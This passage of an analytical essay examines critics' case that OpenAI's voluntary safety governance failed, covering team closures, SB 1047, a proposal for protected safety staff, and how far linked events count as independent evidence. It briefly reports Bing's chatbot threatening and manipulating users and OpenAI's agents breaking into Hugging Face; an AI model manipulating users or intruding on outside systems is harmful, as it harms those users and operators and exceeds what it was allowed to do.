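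OpenAI's best evidence for the merged structure is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Safety concerns evidently could still stop a launch. But OpenAI was under unusual public pressure after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is too early to know whether the company would do the same without that pressure.

The closing of a team does not show that OpenAI was doing less safety work overall. Kokotajlo himself said some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified at the Musk trial that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to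 do.

But Kolter's figure is not comparable to Kokotajlo's 30, because it includes people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse. That number could grow quickly even while research on controlling much more capable systems shrank, because a company with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of guardrails. Kolter said "some" of the old research continued, but neither he nor OpenAI has said how much.

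The closures prove that OpenAI could end a dedicated team whenever it chose, without outside approval, even when the team was less than a year into a publicly announced four-year programme. Closing Superalignment also removed a group whose leaders could ask for computing power and complain publicly when they did not get it. Researchers spread across other departments have to compete with those departments' existing work for time and chips.

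The effect on product launches is less clear. Superalignment had no say over releases, so closing it reduced OpenAI's research capacity without removing a check on launches. Changes to Preparedness could matter more, because that team tests models for catastrophic risks before launch. Under the structure announced in July 2026, its specialists report to Jain, and Jain reports to Glaese, who is responsible for research as well as safety. If research and safety conflict, Glaese has to decide how hard to argue for each. To judge how well this works, outsiders would need to know which launches safety staff had asked OpenAI to delay, before and after the merger, and how often it agreed.

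## Who joined these events into one argument, and how does it run?

Several critics built the case against voluntary governance over eleven months, though none made all of it. They wrote opinion pieces, open letters, Senate testimony and a newsletter, citing different events and reaching different conclusions. Some thought only that OpenAI no longer deserved trust. Others thought its history showed that unusual company structures give way to profit, or that governments had to regulate the whole industry.

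The earliest conclusion was also one of the broadest. On 28 November 2023, a week after the deal that brought Altman back, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) called meaningful self-regulation "a chimera" in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*. The board crisis was the only OpenAI controversy they could draw on. They argued that the pressure to keep building and selling was too strong, and that AI companies had no credible way to commit to going slowly. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government kept relying on voluntary frameworks long after the danger of insecure software was obvious. They took no position on whether AI needed regulating, but argued that any regulation would have to come from outside the companies.

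Lostri and her co-authors assumed that the directors had removed Altman for moving too fast, which later evidence does not support. Part of their argument still holds, because the board lost whatever its reasons were. But readers who doubted their account of the firing had less reason to accept the rest. The events of 2024 gave critics evidence that did not depend on guessing the directors' motives.

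### How the list of events grew

On 22 May 2024, five days after Leike's public complaint, University of Houston law professor Salib connected the board crisis with the closing of the Superalignment team, the team's shortage of compute, and the departures of Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on governance. He concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He did not call for a law or use the exit agreements, which Vox had exposed the week before, in his argument.

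A day later, Fortune (2024) made the same connection more loosely. It wrote that so many of the people leaving had held senior posts in safety, policy and governance that it seemed "difficult to imagine" Altman's leadership had nothing to do with their departures.

Toner and McCauley turned the discussion from OpenAI to self-governance in general. They wrote on 26 May that they had once hoped OpenAI's approach could be "a blueprint for responsible AI development", but their experience on the board had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to start building regulatory frameworks immediately. According to The Decoder (2024), they also counted the later departures of safety staff against OpenAI.

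Their explanation does not quite match their complaint that Altman had not been honest with them, since a chief executive can mislead a board without any profit motive. Profit explains more about how the crisis ended. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and many employees held valuable equity, so both had financial reasons to want the company back to normal.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by current and former employees of AI companies, mentioned no event at OpenAI by name. It added the argument that AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. The signatories did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the financial incentive to avoid oversight, yet they asked the same companies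 for four more pledges. This is less inconsistent than it seems, because they saw employees as a substitute for government oversight until it arrived.

Two of them, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, drew up a much longer list on 22 August. They wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders in support of SB 1047, the state's bill on advanced AI, and gave these reasons for not trusting OpenAI:

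- the exit agreements;
- the early release of GPT-4 in India, against OpenAI's own procedures;
- Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and had threatened users and tried to manipulate them;
- a major security breach, despite the company's claim to have strict internal controls;
- the firing of a colleague, partly for raising concerns about security;
- the departure of prominent safety researchers.

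Some of the items matter more than others, and Microsoft shared responsibility for two of them. Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none had caused a catastrophe, but argued that this was only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. They said the public should therefore treat small failures as a test of the procedures that would later have to handle large ones. They concluded that OpenAI "has not given the public reason for confidence", a more modest claim than Salib's. It puts the burden of proof on the company and does not require anyone to know what its leaders really think about safety.

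In September, Saunders (2024) extended the argument to the rest of the industry in *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee. He said that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed its access controls and stolen GPT-4. He did not think OpenAI was unusual, because "the incentives to prioritize rapid development apply to the entire industry", though all of his examples came from OpenAI. He asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after release, and an independent oversight organisation.

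The longest list appeared in October, when Garrison Lovely wrote about Brundage's resignation in The Obsolete Newsletter. He covered the board crisis, the compute pledge, the exit agreements and the closed teams, and joked that OpenAI was compressing "decades of corporate scandals into a single year". He added the removal of Aleksander Madry from his senior safety post, the company's opposition to SB 1047 and its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business. Lovely suspected that this plan had influenced the timing of Brundage's exit. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him, though he came to accept the change. Lovely concluded that "OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead", while allowing that Brundage himself might have few complaints.

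Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, published the last of the main texts on 28 October. He used the board crisis, the departures and the weakened safety teams to show that a chief executive can remove internal safeguards unless something in the company's structure protects them.

| Text | Date | Events used | What joins them | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lostri and colleagues | 28 Nov 2023 | Board crisis | Commercial pressure | If society wants AI regulated, government must do it |
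| Salib | 22 May 2024 | Board crisis, compute shortage, departures, end of Superalignment | Safety staff losing trust in OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI no longer takes safety seriously |
| Toner and McCauley | 26 May 2024 | Board crisis, later departures | Profit incentives | Governments must regulate |
| *A Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | Confidentiality agreements | Financial incentives and secrecy | Company structures are not enough; companies must let staff speak |
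| Saunders and Kokotajlo | 22 Aug 2024 | Exit agreements, India test, Bing, security failures, departures | A gap between OpenAI's claims and its conduct | California should enact SB 1047 |
| Saunders | 17 Sept 2024 | End of Superalignment, security gaps, hurried releases | The race to develop AI quickly | The whole industry needs outside testing and oversight |
| The Obsolete Newsletter | Oct 2024 | Most of the above, plus Madry's removal and the restructuring plan | A retreat from the founding mission | The old OpenAI is gone |
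| Caputo | 28 Oct 2024 | Board crisis, departures, weakened teams, restructuring plan | The chief executive's power over those who check him | Stronger internal safety bodies, with regulation as well |

None of these writers mentions the week of GPT-4o testing, although The Washington Post reported it in July. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also listed several of the events in a letter to Altman that August.

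### How the departures changed the meaning of the board crisis

Salib argued that the resignations of May 2024 should change what people thought had happened in November 2023. He wrote that it was perhaps possible at the time to read the crisis as "pure corporate politics", with directors who resented a powerful founder, but the departures made that reading harder to believe.

Salib's reasoning depends on what the researchers gave up. For someone who feared advanced AI and wanted to make it safe, OpenAI was arguably the best employer in the world. It had the most capable models to study, plenty of money and talented colleagues, and its employees would be among the first to see real danger and could warn others. If Leike, Kokotajlo and O'Keefe meant what they said about the risks, they were abandoning their best chance to reduce them. Salib thought they would leave only if OpenAI had clearly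 stopped supporting safety work. If the safety staff had good reason to distrust the company's leaders, the directors who fired Altman probably did too.

This is a legitimate way to reason, because later evidence can change the probability of an explanation for an earlier event. Suppose someone in November 2023 thought a safety dispute and a power struggle were equally likely explanations. Suppose also that a wave of resignations by safety staff is twice as likely after a safety dispute as after a power struggle. When the resignations come, the probability of a safety dispute rises from 50% to about 67%. It rises to 80% if the resignations are four times as likely after a safety dispute, and stays at 50% if they are equally likely either way.

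The last case is close to the truth for some of the departures. Sutskever had tried and failed to remove Altman as chief executive, so he would probably have left whatever the dispute was about. Kokotajlo left partly because the three directors had lost their seats, and he could have reacted that way even if he had misunderstood why they fired Altman.

Leike's resignation reveals little about the directors' reasons for the firing, although it looks like the best evidence. He had not been on the board, and he complained about something specific, the shortage of compute. But most of Kahn's sources said that the shortage got worse in the months after the firing.

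Salib also read some of his conclusion into the original event. He wrote that the board had cited a lack of trust that Altman would "candidly share safety-relevant information". In its statement, the board complained about Altman's candour but did not mention safety.

He was still right to doubt that the crisis was only office politics. Sworn testimony in 2026 showed that the directors also distrusted what Altman told them about safety reviews. Murati's account of a 2023 conversation is much better evidence of this than the 2024 resignations.

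### Was the choice really between abandoned safety and deluded staff?

Salib first considered some innocent explanations. Perhaps OpenAI had solved the alignment problem, or had found that it could never build anything dangerous, in which case the Superalignment team was no longer needed and its leaders were clinging to their jobs. He answered that Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on making models more capable. That answer is convincing, and nobody at OpenAI has claimed to have solved the problem.

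Salib also considered an honest disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be. He replied that closing the team only ten months after describing the danger as existential would still be "wildly irresponsible." That may be so, but an irresponsible decision would not prove his claim about the company's attitude, because people can take a risk seriously and still manage it badly.

Salib set this possibility aside and wrote that only two remained. Either the departures signalled "a seismic shift inside OpenAI against taking safety seriously", or the people who left were delusional. He then restated the second option as OpenAI having been "just kidding all along about the risk stuff". These are separate claims, because the company's talk of danger could have been insincere even if its researchers were right to be afraid.

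At least three other explanations are compatible with what happened:

- Altman and his safety researchers disagreed about which kind of safety work was worth doing, as he more or less said in 2026.
- OpenAI still cared about long-term safety, but cared more about keeping ahead of its rivals.
- Some of the researchers expected to do the same work better elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded a company devoted to safe AI, so neither gave up on the problem by leaving.

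A weaker version of Salib's claim is that by May 2024, OpenAI was giving research on controlling much more capable systems a lower priority than it had promised in July 2023. The evidence supports this version fairly well, and it avoids the false choice because it does not require anyone to be deluded or dishonest. Motive matters less to the argument about voluntary governance than Salib suggests, because an honest change of mind can end a public promise as easily as greed can if the promise lasts only as long as the company's leaders agree with it.

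### The argument in eight premises

None of the critics set the argument out formally. Combining their texts gives roughly the following, starting with five premises about OpenAI:

1. Advanced AI could do severe harm, as OpenAI itself has acknowledged.
2. Preventing that harm takes time, staff and computing power that a company could otherwise use to build and sell products.
3. OpenAI adopted safeguards against this pressure, including a board that owed no duty to investors, a compute pledge and a dedicated research team.
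4. When the safeguards conflicted with what OpenAI's management wanted, management won.
5. Outsiders could not easily find out or do anything about it, because the evidence was inside the company, the exit agreements discouraged former staff from talking, and no authority could enforce most of the promises.

If all of this is true, OpenAI cannot be trusted to govern its own safety. To conclude that special corporate structures in general yield to profit, the critics also need a claim about the cause:

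6. The safeguards gave way because of commercial pressure, and would have done so under different people.

To conclude that voluntary governance fails everywhere, so that law is needed, they need two more:

7. Other AI companies are under the same pressure, and their safeguards are no stronger.
8. Legal rules enforced from outside would resist that pressure better.

Salib and Lovely argue only that OpenAI cannot be trusted. Saunders and Kokotajlo agree, though they still hoped that "with appropriate regulation" the company might live up to its mission. The Right to Warn signatories say that special corporate structures are not enough, as do Lostri and her co-authors.

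Toner, McCauley and Saunders go furthest and want governments to regulate the industry, but "fails everywhere" is stronger than what they wrote. Toner and McCauley claimed that self-governance is not *reliable* under the pressure of profit, which allows that some companies may behave well some of the time. Reliability is the more sensible standard for a technology that could kill many people. Caputo also wants outside regulation, but he thinks better-designed structures could resist a chief executive, so he would not accept that all such structures yield to profit.

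The events mostly support the argument's premises about OpenAI. The claim that commercial pressure was the cause is harder to establish. Members of the Superalignment team believed the company was saving its best chips for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. Other explanations are more personal, such as the old board's inexperience and Altman's lack of sympathy for traditional safety research. If a different chief executive with the same investors would have kept and funded the team, the problem was Altman more than the structure.

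The critics also offer little evidence that law would work better. Lostri and colleagues' comparison with cybersecurity is evidence that voluntary rules can fail, but not that binding ones succeed. California's governor rejected a bill partly because he doubted it would work.

### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to turn the argument into law. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to test them for serious dangers, limit the risks they found, and be able to shut a model down completely (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). An outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance every year, and companies would have reported safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

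Google, Meta and OpenAI had already promised the Biden administration that they would manage such risks. SB 1047 would have added legal duties and enforcement, and its supporters relied heavily on the overlap between the bill and those promises. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would require companies to show the public that they were keeping those commitments.

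OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon wrote that the company supported the aim of developing advanced models safely but wanted the federal government to make the rules (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that the bill dealt with national security matters, such as biological and nuclear weapons, for which federal agencies had the expertise. He also warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He cited Biden's executive order, several bills in Congress and the voluntary commitments of July 2023 as evidence of federal progress.

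The same day, Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), he agreed that Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would. He added that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by leaving the state. Wiener slightly overstated his case, because Kwon had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols. But Kwon did not argue that the tests were unreasonable or too expensive, an argument that would have been awkward after OpenAI had promised to carry them out.

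Saunders and Kokotajlo were harsher, writing that Altman had called for regulation before Congress but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They thought this cast doubt on the value of OpenAI's voluntary commitments. An OpenAI spokesperson called their letter a "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*.

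The inference about the commitments is weaker than it sounds, because a company can intend to keep a promise and still not want to face fines, auditors and fifty different state laws. But OpenAI was also offering those commitments as one reason why California did not need to act. That argument depended on people being able to rely on the commitments without enforcement, which the events of 2024 had made harder to believe.

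Some others in the AI industry disagreed with OpenAI. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Leike, supported the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). They argued that companies could feasibly test for severe harms. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared the bill would hurt smaller developers.

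Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message contains no arguments for self-regulation, although Caputo wrote a month later that the veto rested partly on them. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He objected that the bill regulated models by cost and size, although a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security".

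Newsom accepted the claim that voluntary governance is inadequate even though he vetoed SB 1047, and OpenAI also said it wanted federal rules. The bill's supporters and opponents disagreed about which government should act and what a good law would contain, and OpenAI's history could not settle either question. The bill also did not closely fit that history. It would have given staff a protected way to report dangers to the attorney general, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from replacing its board, refusing the Superalignment team computing power or closing the team.

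Wiener briefly made the case against voluntary governance in his office's statement on the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He said the AI companies had made "admirable commitments", but that such commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

He then had more success with narrower bills. In 2025 California enacted SB 53 and New York passed its RAISE Act. In 2026 Illinois passed the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

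In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the lead sponsors of these three laws nevertheless appealed to the companies again. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), they called the recent behaviour of AI agents "a warning shot to us all". *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, explains that they wanted the leading developers to agree to pace their work until safety research caught up. They presented this as a way to act immediately while governments worked to catch up. They also wanted independent verification, which the White House had not arranged in 2023, but the pact would still be voluntary.

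### Caputo's plan for independent safety teams

Caputo drew a different lesson from the board crisis, which was that companies that wanted to regulate themselves should stop relying on the board alone and give more protection to the safety staff below it. His model was the independent agency, a government body that the president cannot easily control. For example, governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president can dismiss them only for cause. The bank funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot cut off its money.

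OpenAI's safety staff had no such protection in October 2024. Under the Preparedness Framework, information about a dangerous model passed through four stages:

1. The Preparedness team tested the model and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee.
2. The group decided whether to send the case to management and the board, and could recommend precautions.
3. Management chose what to do.
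4. The board could overrule management.

The weakness is in the second stage. The chief executive appointed the group's members in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year. If the testers found a danger, the group could decide it was not a real problem and recommend doing nothing. The directors could overrule Altman, but their information came from people he had chosen. At the 2026 trial, McCauley made much the same complaint about the old board.

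Caputo proposed that the board approve appointments to the group, that the company not be free to dismiss its members or the Preparedness staff, and that a separate fund pay for their work whether or not the company was growing. The members and staff would report directly to the board. He admitted that this would slow decisions and use money that could go into useful products. He also noted that American courts had been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons.

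The plan addresses some of what went wrong at OpenAI. A protected budget might have spared the Superalignment team from having to request computing power every quarter, though Caputo meant it for testing staff, not researchers. Protection from removal would have mattered to Madry. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Madry was the only person in a safety role at the company who had any power.

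But the protected staff would still need a board willing and able to back them. OpenAI's directors used their clearest legal power when they fired Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as CEO within a week. Better information might have helped them explain the decision to employees, but it would not have given them control over Microsoft's computing power. The protections would also be voluntary, so a company could later repeal them, much as OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure. Caputo wrote that "some kind of external regulation would still be necessary" even if companies took his advice.

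A law could require such protections, but SB 53 does so only partly, by protecting employees who report certain dangers. OpenAI has since moved in the opposite direction from Caputo's plan by putting its safety teams under its research leadership in July 2026.

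## Are the events separate evidence, or one failure counted several times?

Critics' lists of OpenAI's failures grew longer through 2024, but each added failure strengthens their case only if it happened for at least partly separate reasons. Suppose the Superalignment team lost its computing power because of the board crisis, the researchers resigned over the shortage, and OpenAI closed the team because its leaders had gone. A critic who counts these as four failures is mostly counting the board crisis four times.

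### How likelihood ratios combine

A likelihood ratio, like the one for the silence of former staff, is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. To use it, we multiply our odds that the hypothesis is true by the ratio. Someone who starts at even odds, or 50%, and learns of an event with a ratio of 3 ends up at 3 to 1, or 75%.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain when we can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence. The pieces have to be independent once we take it as settled whether the hypothesis is true, so that learning of one makes the others no more or less likely. If they are not independent, we have to work out the ratio for the second piece on the assumption that the first has already happened:

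combined ratio = ratio for the first event × ratio for the second event, given the first

Consider the hypothesis that OpenAI's safeguards yield to commercial pressure. The evidence is the board crisis, the compute shortage, the resignations of safety staff and the closing of the Superalignment team. Suppose, for illustration, that each event, taken alone, is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the four events are independent, together they are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, times as likely.

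Now suppose the last three events mostly followed from the first. A team whose leader has just tried and failed to remove the chief executive can expect trouble in almost any company. After the crisis, a compute shortage might be 90% likely if the safeguards yield to commercial pressure and 75% likely if they don't, which gives a ratio of only 1.2. If the resignations and the closing also have ratios of 1.2, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 5.

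| Evidence | Combined ratio | Someone who starts at 10% ends at | Someone who starts at 50% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board crisis alone | 3 | 25% | 75% |
| Four linked events | about 5 | 37% | 84% |
| Four independent events | 81 | 90% | 99% |

A sceptic who initially gives the hypothesis a 10% chance should be nearly convinced if the events are independent, but should still think it is probably false if they are linked. So two people can agree about what happened at OpenAI but disagree about how strongly it supports the hypothesis.

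### Did the board crisis cause the later events?

Most of the evidence for a causal chain comes from the five sources who told Kahn that the compute shortage got worse after the crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Some press reports had claimed that Sutskever still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he no longer had access to its work. By their account, the shortage resulted largely from Sutskever's defeat.

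The sixth source said the team had struggled for compute from the beginning. If so, the shortage is separate evidence and should be counted at its full ratio of 3, which raises the combined ratio in the example from about 5 to about 13. Murati's reported remark that the 20% commitment had never been realistic also suggests that the problem began before the crisis. The two accounts are partly compatible, since access that "worsened" may already have been poor.

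The crisis doesn't fully explain the resignations either. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources on AI's risks. In the NZ Herald's version of the article, he said Altman claimed to agree but not much changed. He was thinking of leaving before the directors lost their seats, so the crisis gave him another reason to go.

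A shared cause does not always weaken a case. The philosopher Lydia McGrew makes this point in *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence* (2025), part of a dispute about how to weigh several people's testimony to a miracle. Someone who sees an apple and wonders whether it is real can touch it. If the apple is real, sight and touch should agree, because the same object causes both sensations. A hallucination would be less likely to produce that agreement, so the agreement is good evidence that the apple is real. McGrew argues that dependence is harmful when it would exist even if the hypothesis were false.

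If commercial pressure caused all four events at OpenAI, critics would expect them to be linked as they are, but a failed internal revolt would link most of them just as well. Sutskever tried to remove his boss and lost, his team then lost its standing, and its leaders left. The same sequence could occur at a nonprofit laboratory with no investors, so money need not have played any part.

That explanation cannot account for events outside the chain, such as the exit agreements, which went back to at least 2019, or the India test of 2022. Varied evidence is useful, as McGrew argues, because it is usually hard to explain all of it with a competing hypothesis. The critics' case is therefore stronger when it includes events beyond the Superalignment team.

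### Events that overlap

Some items on the critics' lists also overlap. Leike's complaint about compute when he resigned is evidence of the shortage, and the shortage was part of his reason for leaving. A critic who lists the shortage and the complaint therefore adds little by also listing the resignation.

The team's closing also overlaps with the resignations, because it followed the departure of both leaders. A team that has lost its leaders is much more likely to close, whatever its employer thinks of safety. Salib used the resignations to reinterpret the board crisis, so those two overlap as well. Once the resignations have made us more confident that the crisis was about safety, we cannot give both the resignations and the crisis full weight.

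The India test is both a separate event and part of the board crisis, because Altman's silence about it is one of the few specific examples behind the directors' distrust. If we count the distrust and the silence as separate evidence, we count the silence twice.

### A few people behind many reports

Reports can also depend on one another when they share a source, even if they appear in different places. Kokotajlo gave Vox details of the exit agreements, helped organise the Right to Warn letter, told The New York Times about the India test, wrote to California's leaders with Saunders, and gave Fortune its estimate of how many safety staff had left. He was right about the exit agreements. On India, he told the Times only that he had heard from others that Microsoft lacked the safety board's approval, though later testimony supported him.

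Much of the evidence against Altman from inside the company came from Murati. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that two executives had come to the board in October 2023, described a "toxic atmosphere" and sent screenshots supporting some of their claims. She did not name them, but they were almost certainly Sutskever and Murati. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, so the two executives' documents came largely from her.

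Sutskever then sent the memo to the directors, Farrow and Marantz used it for their *New Yorker* article in April 2026, and Semafor and Zvi wrote about that article. Someone who read all of these could easily feel that the evidence was growing. Fortune (2025) also cited Murati and Sutskever as executives with doubts about Altman, in an article on a collection of criticism known as the OpenAI Files. According to that article's account of Karen Hao's reporting, Murati told staff in 2023 that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". This shows that she held the view herself and was not merely passing on someone else's complaint.

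One especially indirect claim in Sutskever's memo was that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of his previous job for similar behaviour. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Murati told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Toner, citing press reports, said on a podcast in 2024 that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, disputes the *New Yorker* account of the departure, although Zvi thinks Graham's denial does not contradict what the reporters wrote. A well-documented complaint from Altman's earlier career would be valuable evidence because it would come from different people at a different company, but a third-hand one is much weaker.

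Sutskever seems to have learned this lesson. He testified that he now understood "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and saw secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

Stegenga and Menon describe a scientific case with the same weakness. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. The evidence looked varied because they saw it with both electron and light microscopes, and in samples prepared in several ways. Most scientists later concluded that the structure was an artefact, partly because new ways of preparing the bacteria changed what researchers saw. Stegenga and Menon use the term "pseudorobustness" for evidence that seems to come from several independent methods but shares a source of error.

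They add that a shared assumption is harmless if nobody has good reason to doubt it. This helps the critics' case on the exit agreements. Nearly every report on them relies on the same leaked papers, but that hardly matters because OpenAI accepted that the provision existed and apologised for it. The shared source matters a great deal for claims that depend on Murati's judgment of Altman, because the two sides disagree about that judgment.

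Some witnesses against Altman are more independent. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the crisis, and their complaints concern different incidents. According to a *New Yorker* passage that Zvi quotes, Dario Amodei's top demand was that OpenAI keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it instead. As a deal with Microsoft was closing, he found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied it existed until Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman does not remember this. The Amodeis run a competing company, but they did not get the story from Murati or Sutskever, and the contract would show whether the provision existed.

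### Tracing a letter from Congress

On 8 August 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Altman about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. Their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2024), has dozens of footnotes, but several share a source. Eight of the first 37 cite the same New York Times article of 4 June 2024, which the NZ Herald also carried. In the NZ Herald's version, Kokotajlo and Saunders are the only OpenAI insiders who criticise the company in interviews.

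Warren and Trahan cited the article for quite different claims:

- OpenAI put profits and growth first.
- Board members and employees had repeatedly warned that the company was sacrificing safety.
- Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, and had at first denied it.
- A group of employees had lost confidence in OpenAI.

The footnote for the second claim lists no other source. When Warren and Trahan referred to "multiple reports" that OpenAI's leaders put profits before safety, they cited two: the Times article and a Reuters story from November 2023.

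They also misattributed a quotation. They wrote that a group of current and former OpenAI employees had published an open letter "last month" saying they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had come out two months earlier and does not contain those words. It mentions OpenAI only in the list of signatories. The words come from an email that Kokotajlo sent to his team when he resigned in April. The Times had described both the email and the letter in the same article, which probably explains the mistake. The error attributed one man's judgment of OpenAI to thirteen people who had signed a more general appeal.

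Their account of the firing has similar problems. It quoted "board members" as saying that the directors could not believe what Altman told them. Toner said this in her podcast interview, though she did say that all four directors had reached this conclusion. The account also repeated a Reuters report that the board had acted partly because it worried about commercialising advances too early, although OpenAI had published WilmerHale's contrary finding five months before.

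This does not mean that the events did not happen. Microsoft had admitted the India test by the time of the letter, and Campbell later described it under oath. Warren and Trahan also used sources that did not rely on Kokotajlo, including The Washington Post on GPT-4o and The Wall Street Journal on Altman's investments. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from Rain AI, a start-up in which Altman had personally invested more than $1 million. But a reader who judges the evidence by the number of footnotes will overestimate it.

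The letter also shows how political attention can be mistaken for confirmation. Warren and Trahan wrote that a growing group in Congress had "echoed these concerns", citing the letters from Senators Schatz and Grassley. Grassley had good reason to question OpenAI, but he relied on the Post's reporting, so his questions added no evidence about what the company had done.

### How the figures changed in retelling

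Kokotajlo's estimate of departures was later reported without attribution. In August 2024, Goldman attributed the figure of "nearly half" to him in the headline. Two months later, Fortune wrote, without naming him, that by August it "had become clear" that around half of the safety-focused staff had gone.

That same month, Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *End of an Era* that Fortune had reported the loss of "more than half". Kokotajlo's figure of 14 out of 30 is only about two people short of a majority. Leaving out the source matters more, because a reader of either October article would have thought that Fortune had established the number itself, when it came from Kokotajlo, a former employee who had left in April.

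The reported reason for Altman's firing also changed. In 2025 Fortune wrote that the firing "was attributed to" concerns about his leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety", but the board's statement had not mentioned AI safety.

Most of the changes made the case against OpenAI sound broader or more certain than the original source did, but at least one mistake didn't hurt the company. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Murati describes Musk "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. The Standard, reporting the same trial, had her saying this about Altman, which fits the rest of her testimony much better.

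### Can every incident be excused but not the pattern?

Toner, Zvi and the *New Yorker* reporters have a strong reply to anyone who judges the incidents separately. On The TED AI Show, Toner said that Altman could always find an "innocuous sounding explanation" for any single case, but that after years of such cases, the four directors who fired him concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. Farrow and Marantz wrote in the *New Yorker* that a reader might greet each incident in the memos "with a shrug", but Zvi thinks that together they leave little doubt.

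This reasoning is sound if the innocent explanations are independent of one another. To clear Altman completely, all of them have to be true. Suppose there are ten incidents, and each has an innocent explanation that is 80% likely to be right. The probability that all ten are right is then 0.8^10, or about 11%. Someone can find each explanation plausible and still reasonably doubt that they are all true. Taylor and Summers had a fair answer to the complaint about ChatGPT's release, but answering one complaint in ten raises that probability only slightly.

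The argument is stronger because the evidence comes from different people. Toner says the directors had been dealing with their own problems with Altman for years before the two executives approached them. Farrow and Marantz add that Amodei and Sutskever were never close friends but came to similar conclusions. An innocent explanation has to account for the experiences of the directors, the executives and the Amodeis, and a misunderstanding with one of them would explain little about the others.

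But the multiplication fails if one innocent explanation covers many incidents at once. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Altman was just overworked, disorganised and too eager to please whoever he was talking to. That could account for the same job offered to two people, the conflicting stories about a live stream and the things he forgot to tell the board. The probability that he meant no harm then cannot fall below 40%, however many such incidents the critics add. The reporting gives this reading some support. When the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception, in a call after the firing, he reportedly answered, "I can't change my personality." An unnamed board member told the reporters that he strongly wanted people to like him, but also that he cared very little about the consequences of deceiving them.

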